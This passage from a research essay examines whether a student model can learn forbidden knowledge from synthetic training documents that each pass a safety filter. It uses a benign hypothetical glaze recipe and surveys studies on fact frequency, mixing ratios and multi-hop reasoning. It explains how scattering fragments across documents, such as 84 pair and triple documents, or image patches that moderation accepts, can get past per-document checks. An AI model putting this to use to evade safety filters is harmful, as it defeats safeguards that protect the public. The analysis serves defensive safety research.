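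The researchers therefore ask what a filter that controls only single exchanges can guarantee about *k* of them. Their theorem takes a collection Φ of starting beliefs, a malicious question, a bound *ε* > 0 and a filter that satisfies the (1, *ε*) bound without looking at earlier exchanges. It states that:

sup *I*(*p*; *C*ₖ) ≤ *kε* + Σ *I*(*y*ⱼ; *C*ⱼ₋₁ | *p*)

Here *C*ₖ is the record of all *k* exchanges, *y*ⱼ is the *j*th exchange, and *C*ⱼ₋₁ is the record of the exchanges before it. The sum runs from *j* = 2 to *k*, and "sup" means the worst case over all beliefs in Φ and all sets of *k* questions. All the leakages count only forbidden answers.

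The term *kε* is the sum of the allowances. The other term measures how much the replies depend on each other once the user's target is fixed, and it is zero if they are deterministic or independent given that target, as the eight settings are. With secret sharing, it can be as large as the secret itself, however small *ε* is. A developer who uses only the allowances has to assume the dependence is zero, and checking documents one at a time cannot test that assumption.

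Even where allowances simply add, each document's allowance is very small. If a developer accepts a total leak of 0.1 bits from a million documents, each document may leak 0.0000001 bits. The gardening column, with its one setting, exceeds that by a factor of about 33 million, and almost anything useful about glazes or kilns would also exceed it.

Glukhov and colleagues also calculate how much such a limit reduces a model's usefulness. One filter they analyse gives the real reply with probability *t* and otherwise a safe one, such as an empty string. The probability *t* is *ε* divided by the worst possible leak from a single unfiltered exchange, capped at 1. If safe replies are useless to an honest user, the model's expected usefulness falls to *t* times its original value. A developer who applied the same rule to the million documents, with a worst leak of 3.3 bits, would keep each one with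 a probability of about 0.00000003, so the expected number kept would be 0.03.

That filter is crude, and a more refined one could do better. But the researchers also prove a limit for every filter that meets the bound. Honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know is not already determined by the forbidden knowledge, or if the replies make an adversary more confident of permitted answers. A history of the Corran pottery could pass such a filter, but advice on cooling a kiln slowly would be less likely to, since it overlaps with the recipe.

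Developers could try dividing the total allowance unequally. Most of a million documents have nothing to do with glazes, so in principle they need no allowance, and the pottery documents could have more. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) proves a bound for repeated sessions that permits unequal allowances. If session *j* changes the probabilities of what an observer sees by at most *ε*ⱼ, then the observer's total advantage in telling two possible secrets apart is at most the sum of the *ε*ⱼ. The proof switches the sessions from one secret to the other, one at a time, and adds up the changes. The bound has no separate term for dependence between sessions, because each *ε*ⱼ must hold even given everything the observer saw earlier.

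For a corpus, that condition means keeping a running total of the estimated rise from each document, given all the earlier ones. The total would jump by 0.9 at the eighth setting. This would work, but it is no longer a check of single documents, because whoever keeps the total must know what the earlier ones taught.

Some experimental evidence suggests that checks that share information also interfere less with benign tasks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies groups of AI agents in which each agent holds part of a private fact and no single part reveals it. When agents reasoned individually about what an adversary wanted, leakage fell, but they became noticeably worse at benign tasks. When agents consulted each other before answering, they struck a better balance between preventing leaks and doing benign tasks. This evidence is only suggestive because agents answering questions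 differ from documents in a corpus.

### Is the worst case the right case?

These allowances are strict largely because of the person they guard against. The (*k*, *ε*) bound must hold for every set of *k* questions, including the most damaging one, and for every starting belief in Φ. Φ may include the belief of someone who already knows seven of the eight settings. The gardening column raises that person's chance of getting the last setting right from one in ten to certainty. Critics of the mosaic theory object to officials who assume such an adversary.

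An ordinary data pipeline works through a list of topics or rewrites web pages, and nobody chooses its documents to complete a glaze recipe, as such a questioner would. If each setting had an independent one-in-two chance of appearing in the corpus, the chance of all eight appearing would be 1 in 256. A rule designed for the worst set of questions would discard many pottery documents to prevent something that usually would not happen.

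This is a good objection to tiny allowances for every document, but it has limits. If each setting independently had a 90% chance of appearing, all eight would appear 43% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a pipeline that writes dozens of books on one topic tends to cover it thoroughly. A user of the finished student could also be the worst-case questioner, free to choose any questions even though nobody chose the documents with those questions in mind.

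The developer has one actual corpus to consider, not the worst of every possible corpus, so the useful quantity is *H(D)* for that corpus and a realistic reader. When the reader is a student model, *H(D)* depends on how many of the eight settings the model retains from documents that may each mention a setting only once.

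## Does a student learn facts that are thinly spread?

A student model will probably not retain a fact that appears only once among billions of training tokens. In most experiments, a model has to see a fact tens or hundreds of times to learn it, and it needs more exposures when unrelated text makes up more of the training mix. If each setting of the Corran blue glaze appeared in only one document, the student would most likely learn none of them. Synthetic corpora often restate the same facts, which makes learning more likely.

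### How many times a fact must appear

During training, each mention of a fact shifts the model's weights slightly towards predicting it, and later text on other subjects can undo part of the shift. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Chang and others inserted invented facts into a model's training at intervals. The model learned a little from each exposure and then lost some of it.

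In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) invented 20,000 people, gave each one six facts, such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed their biographies into web text for a training run of a billion tokens. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. The models had about 40 million parameters (adjustable weights) and rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models with 360 million parameters kept improving over more exposures. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

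Models sometimes learn rare facts. *LMEnt* (2025) reports an 8% gain for facts with one to ten mentions and a 5.2% loss for facts with more than a thousand. It counts a fact as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly, which is a lenient test. Still, a developer can't rely on a low number of mentions to keep a model from learning a fact.

Validation loss, the usual measure of training progress, also would not show whether the student had learned the fragments. It is the average error in predicting text that the model has not trained on. Lu and Zhang trained the same model with ordinary arithmetic and with a 4-bit format that takes less compute. In the web-text runs, the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to learn the same facts, yet its validation loss was only about 2% higher. Rare facts make up too little of the text to move the average much, so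 one student could know more of the glaze's settings than another with nearly the same loss.

### When other text crowds a fact out

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found that a model can see a fact thousands of times and still not learn it. The researchers invented up to 2.56 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each time a person's biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, each in one of five wordings. They mixed the biographies with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer.

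The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training text. In one comparison, three models of 70 million parameters were each trained on every biography about 400 times, but with different amounts of web text in between. The model with a mixing ratio of 80% recalled 87% of the facts. The model at 40% recalled 40%, and the model at 20% recalled 0.5%, about as many as it would get by guessing.

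The change is abrupt. With a fixed amount of training, the 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing at ratios up to 25%, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on four times as many biographies, scored near zero at a ratio of 30% but 80% at a ratio of 40%. When the researchers held the ratio fixed and enlarged the model, accuracy again stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to over 60%. They saw a similar jump in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though they trained those models on much less text.

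Longer training barely helped. At a ratio of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model 16 times longer, so that each biography came up about 3,000 times, and the larger one 4 times longer, so that each came up about 200 times. (The paper swaps these two counts, but its stated settings imply this order.) Both models still scored near zero.

The researchers explain this by comparing the model to somebody packing a knapsack. A model can store only a limited number of bits, and training favours whatever lowers the average loss most. Let *r* be the mixing ratio, *p* the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and *L*(*M*) the lowest loss on web text that a model with a capacity of *M* bits can reach. One more bit spent on the biographies lowers the total loss by *rp*. The same bit spent on web text lowers it by (1 − *r*) times the slope of *L*. An ideal model therefore learns the biographies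 only if:

*rp* > (1 − *r*) |*L*′(*M*)|

A model can always learn more from web text, but each extra bit of capacity used on it helps less than the one before. In a large enough model, the next bit is better used on the biographies. Every biography appears equally often, so they all become worth learning at the same model size, which explains the jump. Longer training does not change how much a bit helps on either source.

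Loss on web text usually falls as a power of model size *M*, with exponent *α*. If it does, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1 / *M*¹⁺ᵅ. Gu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 biographies that varied widely in frequency and together made up 1% of the training mix. They measured an exponent of 1.152 for this relationship, where the theory predicted 1.283. With exponents in this range, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer. Published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families followed a similar trend on questions drawn from Wikidata, with page views as a stand-in for frequency. A larger student could therefore learn the recipe for Corran blue from a corpus that taught a smaller one nothing about it.

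The glaze's eight settings would take up almost none of the student's capacity. They amount to 26.6 bits, and a model can store about two bits per parameter, by an estimate that Gu and colleagues cite. But learning the settings would lower the average loss too little for training to favour them.

Lu and Zhang's models were smaller, yet they learned facts after far fewer exposures. The two results are more consistent if we count exposures per billion tokens of training text. Lu and Zhang's run lasted a billion tokens, so their models needed 10 to 100 exposures per billion tokens. The 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography only about 6 times per billion tokens at a mixing ratio of 20%, and about 9 times at 30%, where it began to learn.

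Extrapolating that figure to a large student is speculative, but it gives a sense of scale. If the threshold kept falling at either the measured or the predicted rate, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need roughly 13 to 33 mentions of a fact to learn it.

Near the threshold, small changes in the mix can greatly affect accuracy. At a ratio of 20%, the 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4% when it trained on facts about all 1.28 million people. When the researchers dropped half of the people at random and kept the ratio the same, the others appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the people, but only 1.2% when they kept 62.5%. Shorter wording also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added brief entries with only a name, birth date and occupation to a set of Wikipedia biographies, again without raising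 the ratio, and the model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

These biographies are unusually uniform. Gu and colleagues caution that facts in real text vary in difficulty and may each have their own threshold, so a real student might learn the glaze's settings gradually rather than all at once.

### What a teacher's text changes

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, showed how much restating can help. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with four-choice questions about 265 articles and short books, which totaled about 1.3 million tokens. Without access to the texts, the model answered 39.5% correctly. Further training on the texts themselves made it slightly worse. The researchers then had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how every pair and every group of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens,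 and training on them raised accuracy to 56.2%. Training on repeated rewordings of the texts helped much less.

Suppose a teacher did the same with the eight settings of Corran blue, writing one document for each of the 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Each setting would appear in 28 of the 84 documents, which is within the rough range of 13 to 33 mentions for a large student. No document would give more than three settings, so a reader of any one document would have at most one chance in 100,000 of guessing the rest. A per-document classifier could rightly pass all 84. Yang and colleagues' method starts from a source text that contains everything, and a filter should already have removed a page with the whole recipe, but a teacher that writes from memory does not need such a page.

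How documents are restated also matters. Lee and colleagues took 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports and trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on them in several forms, using the same number of tokens each time. In the test closest to ordinary pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about the documents before this training. Repeating the originals raised the score to 37.2%, and mixing in nine paraphrases of each raised it to 37.5%. Rewriting the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers raised it to 42.3%, even though the questions came from sentences in the originals. The rewritten versions helped larger models more and gave the smallest almost no advantage. Eleven versions of the teacher, some much weaker than others, produced nearly equal results.

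Lee and colleagues also attribute a disagreement about paraphrases to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used small batches and found that paraphrasing raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, while Chang and others used large batches and found that it made learning worse. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, paraphrases helped at small batch sizes and lost their advantage at large ones. Developers normally pretrain large models with large batches, so we probably can't infer much about an ordinary student from the 96.6% figure.

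More synthetic text does not always teach more. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared existing recipes on the same kind of reading questions Yang and colleagues used. All of them levelled off as the synthetic text grew to 700 million tokens, even with a stronger teacher. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that paraphrases and synthetic questions levelled off too, while a more varied method based on active reading kept improving results up to 4 billion words. Recall of specific facts fell as the pool of documents grew, but the researchers recovered it by adding more ordinary pretraining text and raising the learning rate. The tested material then made up as little as 2.5% of the mix, so dilution does not always prevent learning.

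Even text written to teach individual facts leaves many of them unlearned. The method in *AFCS* (2026) generates training text around separate facts from its sources. After 20 billion tokens of further training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on PopQA, which tests facts of varying popularity, rose from 23.1% to 29.8%. Two rephrasing methods reached 25.7% and 26.4%. On the harder SimpleQA test, the score rose only from 3.6% to 5.6%, though the source text may not have contained all the answers. Broader comparisons are less informative. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for instance, trained a new model on 21 billion tokens for each recipe, but compared the recipes by average benchmark scores, which would not show whether a student had learned one rare fact.

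Harmless background text may help too. Lee and colleagues found that models learned more from a document when they also trained on textbooks covering its prerequisites. The textbooks did not reliably help more than using the same number of tokens for the document itself. A student that already knows a lot about pottery might still need fewer mentions of Corran blue.

A teacher may also use names and numbers more consistently than people do. Three potters might use three names for the same glaze and round its temperature differently, so their mentions would be split among several versions of the fact. A teacher that always writes "Corran blue" and "1,265 °C" would repeat a single version. This is a plausible inference, but none of these experiments measured it. Consistency can also reduce the leak, because a teacher that has learned the wrong temperature may repeat it in every document.

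### Which topics the prompts reach

A teacher writes about the topics in its prompts, so it may have learned a fact that never appears in the corpus. Liang, Ye and colleagues first tested whether narrow content in a teacher's training data reaches the text it writes, in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025). They planted such content, for example uniformly positive comments about Donald Trump, and had the teacher answer ordinary queries. Less than 0.1% of the synthetic text contained the planted material.

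The researchers explained this by examining over 4.3 million queries from three public datasets. Between 0.00% and 0.24% of the queries touched on the planted subjects, depending on the dataset and topic. They argue that planting far more content would not help, since whoever plants it does not choose the queries. By the same logic, a teacher model that can reproduce the glaze recipe perfectly will seldom output it if hardly any prompts concern glazes.

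However, 0.1% can be a lot of text. If documents average 500 tokens, that is 2,000 documents per billion tokens, far above the 9 or so mentions per billion at which the 70-million-parameter model began to learn. Those documents would be spread across many facts about their topic, but a student could well learn some of them.

Textbook pipelines also choose their prompts differently. The queries in these datasets served to train chat assistants and teach mathematical reasoning, and nobody designed them to cover every subject evenly, whereas Tao and colleagues' pipeline worked through a long list of academic topics. If the list included ceramics, the teacher would probably write repeatedly about mixing, drying, firing and cooling, and the settings of a glaze would naturally appear in those chapters. Facts that are rare on the web may therefore not be rare in the synthetic corpus.

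### From single settings to the whole recipe

Suppose the corpus contains all eight settings and the student recalls each one independently with probability *q*. The chance that it recalls all eight is *q*⁸. The last column of the table gives the chance that it recalls at least five, which is enough for a potter with a thousand test tiles.

| Chance of recalling each setting | All eight | At least five |
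|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | Over 0.999 |

A student that recalls each setting correctly 90% of the time therefore gives the complete recipe less than half the time. To give the complete recipe 90% of the time, it would have to recall each setting correctly about 98.7% of the time.

The patient potter's better odds depend on knowing which settings the student has forgotten. If the student has forgotten three of the eight but invents values for them and sounds equally sure of every answer, the potter has to consider every combination in which up to three answers are wrong. There are 43,165 of these, compared with a thousand when the potter knows which three are missing.

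Recall of the eight settings is unlikely to be independent, though. They belong to one glaze, so they tend to appear in the same books, under the same name and about equally often. A student large enough to learn one of them may well learn all of them, as happened with Gu and colleagues' biographies. If the student always recalled either all eight or none, a recall of 0.9 per setting would give a 0.9 chance of recalling the whole recipe, compared with 0.43 under independence.

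Other kinds of dependence lower the chance of recalling the whole recipe. If learning one setting made the student more likely to confuse it with another, the student would tend to miss different settings at different times. In the extreme case, where it never missed two settings at once, a student that recalled each setting 90% of the time would recall the whole recipe only 20% of the time. If it recalled each setting 99% of the time, the possible range for the whole recipe would be much narrower, from 92% to 99%.

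The average can also be high when one setting is rarely recalled. If a student recalls seven settings with probability 0.99 and the eighth with probability 0.27, its average is still 0.9, but if recall is independent, it gives the whole recipe only about a quarter of the time. To estimate the danger from a corpus, a developer therefore needs to measure recall of each fragment, especially the rarest, and needs some evidence of whether the student tends to learn the fragments together.

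## Can a model join facts from separate documents?

A student model might learn all eight settings of Corran blue and still be unable to give the recipe, because it learned each setting from a different document. Language models join such facts well when they can write each one down before using it. They do much worse when they have to answer immediately, although the newest models have improved.

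A model can join facts most easily by writing out its reasoning, which is called chain of thought. When someone asks how to fire the glaze, the student model writes the top temperature, then the time at that temperature, then the cooling rate. Each fact it writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

In silent composition, the student combines facts without writing them down. For example, one document might mention that a potter fires Corran blue at the same temperature as her roof tiles, and another that she fires the tiles at 1,265 °C. The student has composed the two facts silently if, when asked how hot she fires Corran blue, it answers "1,265 °C" without first writing anything about the tiles.

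A student might also infer something that no document states. If thousands of kiln logs record the temperature of each firing and how the glaze turned out, the logs together imply the right temperature.

None of these facts is in the user's prompt, so all of this is out-of-context reasoning. But success at one kind of out-of-context reasoning is weak evidence of success at another, and researchers have tested the kinds separately.

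### Two new facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) compared how well models combine facts with and without writing out their reasoning. They invented 693 groups of three names, with two facts linking the names in each group. In one group, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-step question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

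Invented facts suit this test better than real ones because they prevent a model from guessing the answer from names it has often seen together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because her name and the country's often appear in the same text. The paper therefore excludes questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in training.

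Balesni and his co-authors fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on their invented facts. They worded each question and its answer in 30 different ways. For 450 of the groups, the training data also included the two-step question, answered once with written reasoning and once without, so that the models could learn to handle such questions. For the other 243 groups, the models saw only the single facts, in separate documents. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about those 243 groups.

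All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered the new two-step questions with good accuracy when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for a city taken from another question.

Models' success at joining facts with written reasoning matters more for mosaic leakage than their failure without it, because anyone who downloads an open-weight student can let it reason in writing before it answers. A developer who tests a student only with short, immediate answers could wrongly conclude that it cannot join the fragments it has learned.

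However, the experiment made written reasoning easy, because the models had practised on 450 similar groups and each question indicated which facts to look up. A request for the recipe for Corran blue doesn't list the eight settings. A student that knows ordinary pottery would probably recall the temperature and the cooling rate, but it might not recall an unusual requirement, such as 31 hours of drying, unless the user asked about it.

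### Why silent composition fails

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. To answer the question about Russ, a model must find Hay in one layer and then look up Hay's birth city in a later one. If it stored the birth city in an earlier layer, it would find Hay too late to look up the city.

Balesni and his co-authors doubted that this was the whole explanation, since random storage would put the two facts in the right order about half the time. They tested it anyway by training earlier layers of Llama on the spouses and later layers on the birth cities. The model still could not answer directly. They then added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the name linking the two facts, Hay, partway through its layers. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on but not for new ones.

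Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial symbolic facts and on two-step questions about some of those facts. The model learned all the single facts. With enough training, it also answered new two-step questions, but only if the second fact had already been the second step of a training question. In terms of the invented couples, it could find the birth city of Russ's spouse only if it had practised looking up Hay's birth city as the second half of another question.

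Zhang and his co-authors traced this to how retrieval is split between the model's layers. When the model trains on the single fact that Hay's birth city is Showing, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers identify Hay, so the upper layers have to retrieve the city, which they never learned to do for this fact. To test this explanation, they gave the upper layers extra training on the facts those layers had not learned to retrieve, presented in the internal form that a two-step question would produce. Accuracy on the questions that had failed rose substantially.

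This would also explain the failure with invented couples, because the birth cities in the test groups had never served as a second step. The small model was trained on symbols rather than prose, though, and a large student model may split the computation between its layers differently.

### Facts that share a document, and facts already known

Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. When Balesni and colleagues put the two facts about each couple in the same training document, Llama began to answer some of the two-step questions without writing anything first. It could also do this without any fine-tuning when the facts were in the prompt, even when they were mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. The researchers suggest that when the facts share a document, the model can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing, without going through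 Hay. If so, the model does part of the joining during training.

Synthetic corpora may contain many such documents. If a teacher wrote about the glaze's settings two at a time, as Yang and Band's teacher did with the ideas in its sources, the student could learn the settings in pairs and would have fewer pieces to join.

The researchers also tested whether a model could join a new fact to one it had learned in its original training. They created 17 sets of facts that linked invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They taught Llama only these facts and then asked two-step questions about the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions directly, compared with almost none when both facts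 were new.

Even when Llama had already learned the second fact, it usually failed to use it, but it succeeded more often than chance would explain. Balesni and his co-authors could not explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference. The work on small transformers suggests a possible reason. Web text probably mentions the creator of Scala in many contexts, and training on some of these may have taught the model to use the fact as a second step. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama.

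The mixed case is closer to a real procedure than the invented couples are. A student model has usually learned a good deal of general chemistry or engineering already, and a synthetic corpus might add only a few unfamiliar facts. If the student has already learned how kilns behave, and the corpus adds that Corran blue needs the same cooling as a common type of stoneware, the student's general knowledge supplies the other half of the inference.

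### What newer models can do without writing

These models are all old now. Tests from 2026 show that training on more text does not by itself guarantee silent composition, but that at least one new model is far better at it.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models did not have to recall any from training. It gave three birth years, then three statements linking people who shared a birth year, then a question that required combining one link with one year. Most models did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Changing the wording or the subject of the questions made little difference.

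GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, did much better on questions about real facts. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts with instructions to answer immediately and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning for any of the answers.

In one series, Subramani used a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The simplest version named the capital, and the others required the model to identify it through progressively more steps.

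| How the question identified the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage chains of roughly four or five steps, including some rare facts, and Sol two or three. These figures are rough because the test was informal, and the questions in the table are among those Subramani found most instructive. A model might also skip a step by guessing. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

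*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison, covering 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. On a task that requires following a chain of lookups, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, even with chains of ten. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra scored 77%.

The post also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that Astra has an even chance of completing silently. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra had nearly perfect scores on many of the real benchmarks, so the researchers got this range by assuming it would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks. A commenter objected that Astra might well complete some of those longer tasks, in which case the estimate would be too low.

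Astra's design may explain part of the improvement. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to look up a fact in its early layers. When Zhang and colleagues added a loop to their small transformer, it handled every type of two-step question, including the ones it had always failed. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes the change to Astra's greater general intelligence, but considers this explanation insufficient because something in the model must still carry out the extra lookups.

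Developers can also train models for silent reasoning. The method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-step questions, including when the fine-tuning data supplied the facts. The earlier failures therefore probably reflect how those models worked and what they trained on, rather than a limit on all language models.

The tests of Astra do not show whether it could combine facts from separate documents in a synthetic corpus. Subramani's questions used facts about rivers, airports and scientists that appear all over the web, often in the same documents. In these tests, Astra was never trained on two invented facts in separate documents and then asked to combine them, a task the older models failed completely. A developer cannot safely assume that a new student model would also fail.

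### Inferring what no document gives

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless puzzles to test whether a model could piece together hints spread across its training documents to recover knowledge that developers had removed from them.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave five well-known cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". The training documents gave only distances and compass directions between a coded city and cities with their real names. In one example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a large circle on the globe. A second distance usually leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third is normally enough to choose between them. A few documents together therefore almost identify the city, though no single one does. The researchers made the task harder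 by adding small errors to the distances and leaving out all cities within 2,000 km of the coded one.

The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each for one pass over 25,225 examples, with 5,045 examples for each of five coded cities. None of the examples named a coded city or asked what it was. When the researchers then asked for a city's name, without allowing written reasoning, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use a city's identity to answer other questions. When asked what people commonly eat there, they assigned the right food an average probability of 57%, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

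Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden information:

- In *Coins*, the documents gave the results of single coin flips, and the model had to estimate how biased each coin was.
- In *Functions*, they gave inputs and outputs of an unknown function, such as adding 14, and the model had to write its definition.
- In *Mixture of Functions*, each document used one of two unknown functions without naming either, and the model had to identify the pair.
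- In *Parity Learning*, the documents gave the sum of several hidden bits, recorded only as even or odd, and the model had to find each bit.

Parity Learning closely resembles the secret-sharing example, because the XOR of a set of bits depends only on whether their sum is even or odd. After training on many sums, GPT-3.5 gave the correct bits an average probability of 80%. But these documents named the bits in each sum and showed how to add them. The secret-sharing documents had no such labels, so this result does not show that a student could find a secret hidden that way.

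GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They did not train GPT-4 on the Functions task because of the cost. GPT-4's advantage suggests that stronger models infer more, but the two models may have differed in design and fine-tuning method as well as size.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without allowing written reasoning. The model did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on Locations (the hidden-city task), Coins and Parity Learning. Going from 10 to 200 documents helped little or not at all. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the answers during training, rather than recalling the documents and combining them when asked. GPT-4 did better with documents in the prompt in preliminary tests, so this weakness may not apply to later models.

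Putting the facts in the prompt did help with the invented couples. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Joining two clearly stated facts takes one step once both are in the prompt, but estimating a position from dozens of noisy distances takes a long calculation, which the models were not allowed to write out.

Even the fine-tuned models failed often. They wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including one that added 883, but struggled with some that combined multiplication and addition. Their scores on Mixture of Functions were poor, though better than guessing. In Coins, they rarely stated the bias accurately, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time assigned more probability to 80% than models trained on a 70% coin did. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined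 evidence from many documents.

Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in dangerous subjects, where the inferences would be much more complex. Their fine-tuning data also contained little except the puzzle. In an ordinary corpus, unrelated text would surround the observations, which can stop a student from learning even a stated fact, as the last section described. But the researchers did not look for the smallest number of examples that would work, so 5,045 per city may be far more than a model needs.

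### Images cut into patches

Models that process images can also combine pieces from separate training examples. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, call this ability visual stitching. They collected three sets of 20 images, one each of foods, animals and landmarks, and gave each image an invented code such as "ar957". They then cut each image into 4, 16 or 64 patches and fine-tuned models on single patches, each labelled with the code of its image.

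In the easier test, a model was given the whole image, which it had never seen in training, and ranked the 20 codes. Its score was the average number of wrong codes ranked above the correct one, so a perfect model would score 0 and a model that guessed would score 9.5. With 4 or 16 patches, most models scored close to 0. The worst score in any of the three sets, for foods cut into 64 patches, was below 3.

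The harder test gave the model only words, such as "Eiffel Tower", and checked whether it linked them to the right code. To pass, the model had to understand what the patches showed. Most models did better than chance with large patches. With 64 patches, most performed almost at random on foods and animals, although two families of Qwen models did better. Small models consistently failed, but the largest were not always the best, and models of around 10 billion parameters generally did as well as any.

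A single patch, such as one showing the top of the Eiffel Tower, can sometimes be enough to identify the whole image. To check for this, Zhou and his co-authors removed the patches that a model could already identify and trained only on the ambiguous ones. Scores fell but stayed well above chance, so the models had combined some of the patches. They also found that moderation software often accepts patches from an image that it would reject as a whole.

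A similar difference between the two tests can arise with text. A student may recall a setting when a question resembles the document that contained it, but fail when asked for the whole recipe in other words. The shared code also made the patches much easier to combine, just as the name "Corran blue" would help a student connect eight documents about the glaze.

### From facts to a procedure

In most of these experiments, the model had to produce something short, such as a city, a code or the definition of a function. A procedure also involves ordered steps, exact quantities and skills that are hard to put into words. Some ways of joining facts could supply these better than others.

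Eight steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways, but seven facts of the form "drying comes directly after mixing" fix the whole sequence. A student that writes these facts down can follow the chain step by step. Without writing anything down, it would have to keep track of seven links, which is more than Subramani estimates Astra can manage with facts recalled from training. Often the student will need fewer links, because general knowledge rules out most orders. For example, potters who fire a pot before glazing it always fire it again afterward. The difficult cases are procedures with an unusual order that only the scattered documents reveal.

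A student that reasons in writing can also do most calculations with known quantities. If one document gives 840 ml of water per kilogram of powder and the user has 2.5 kilograms, the student can multiply to get 2,100 ml. Silent reasoning is usually enough for simple arithmetic too, since GPT-5.5 and Astra both scored 100% on an arithmetic benchmark without writing anything down.

Inferring an unknown quantity from observations is less precise. GPT-3.5 estimated distances best for distant cities, but even there its estimates for cities it had not trained on were off by an average of 283 km. It could still name Paris, probably because few famous cities lie near any given point, so a rough position was enough. A rough estimate of a kiln temperature can't be matched to a short list of famous answers. If the plausible temperatures for Corran blue were ten degrees apart, the student would have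 to infer the right one to within about five degrees, and errors in the logs could easily hide a difference that small. The user might then have a useful range to test instead of a recipe.

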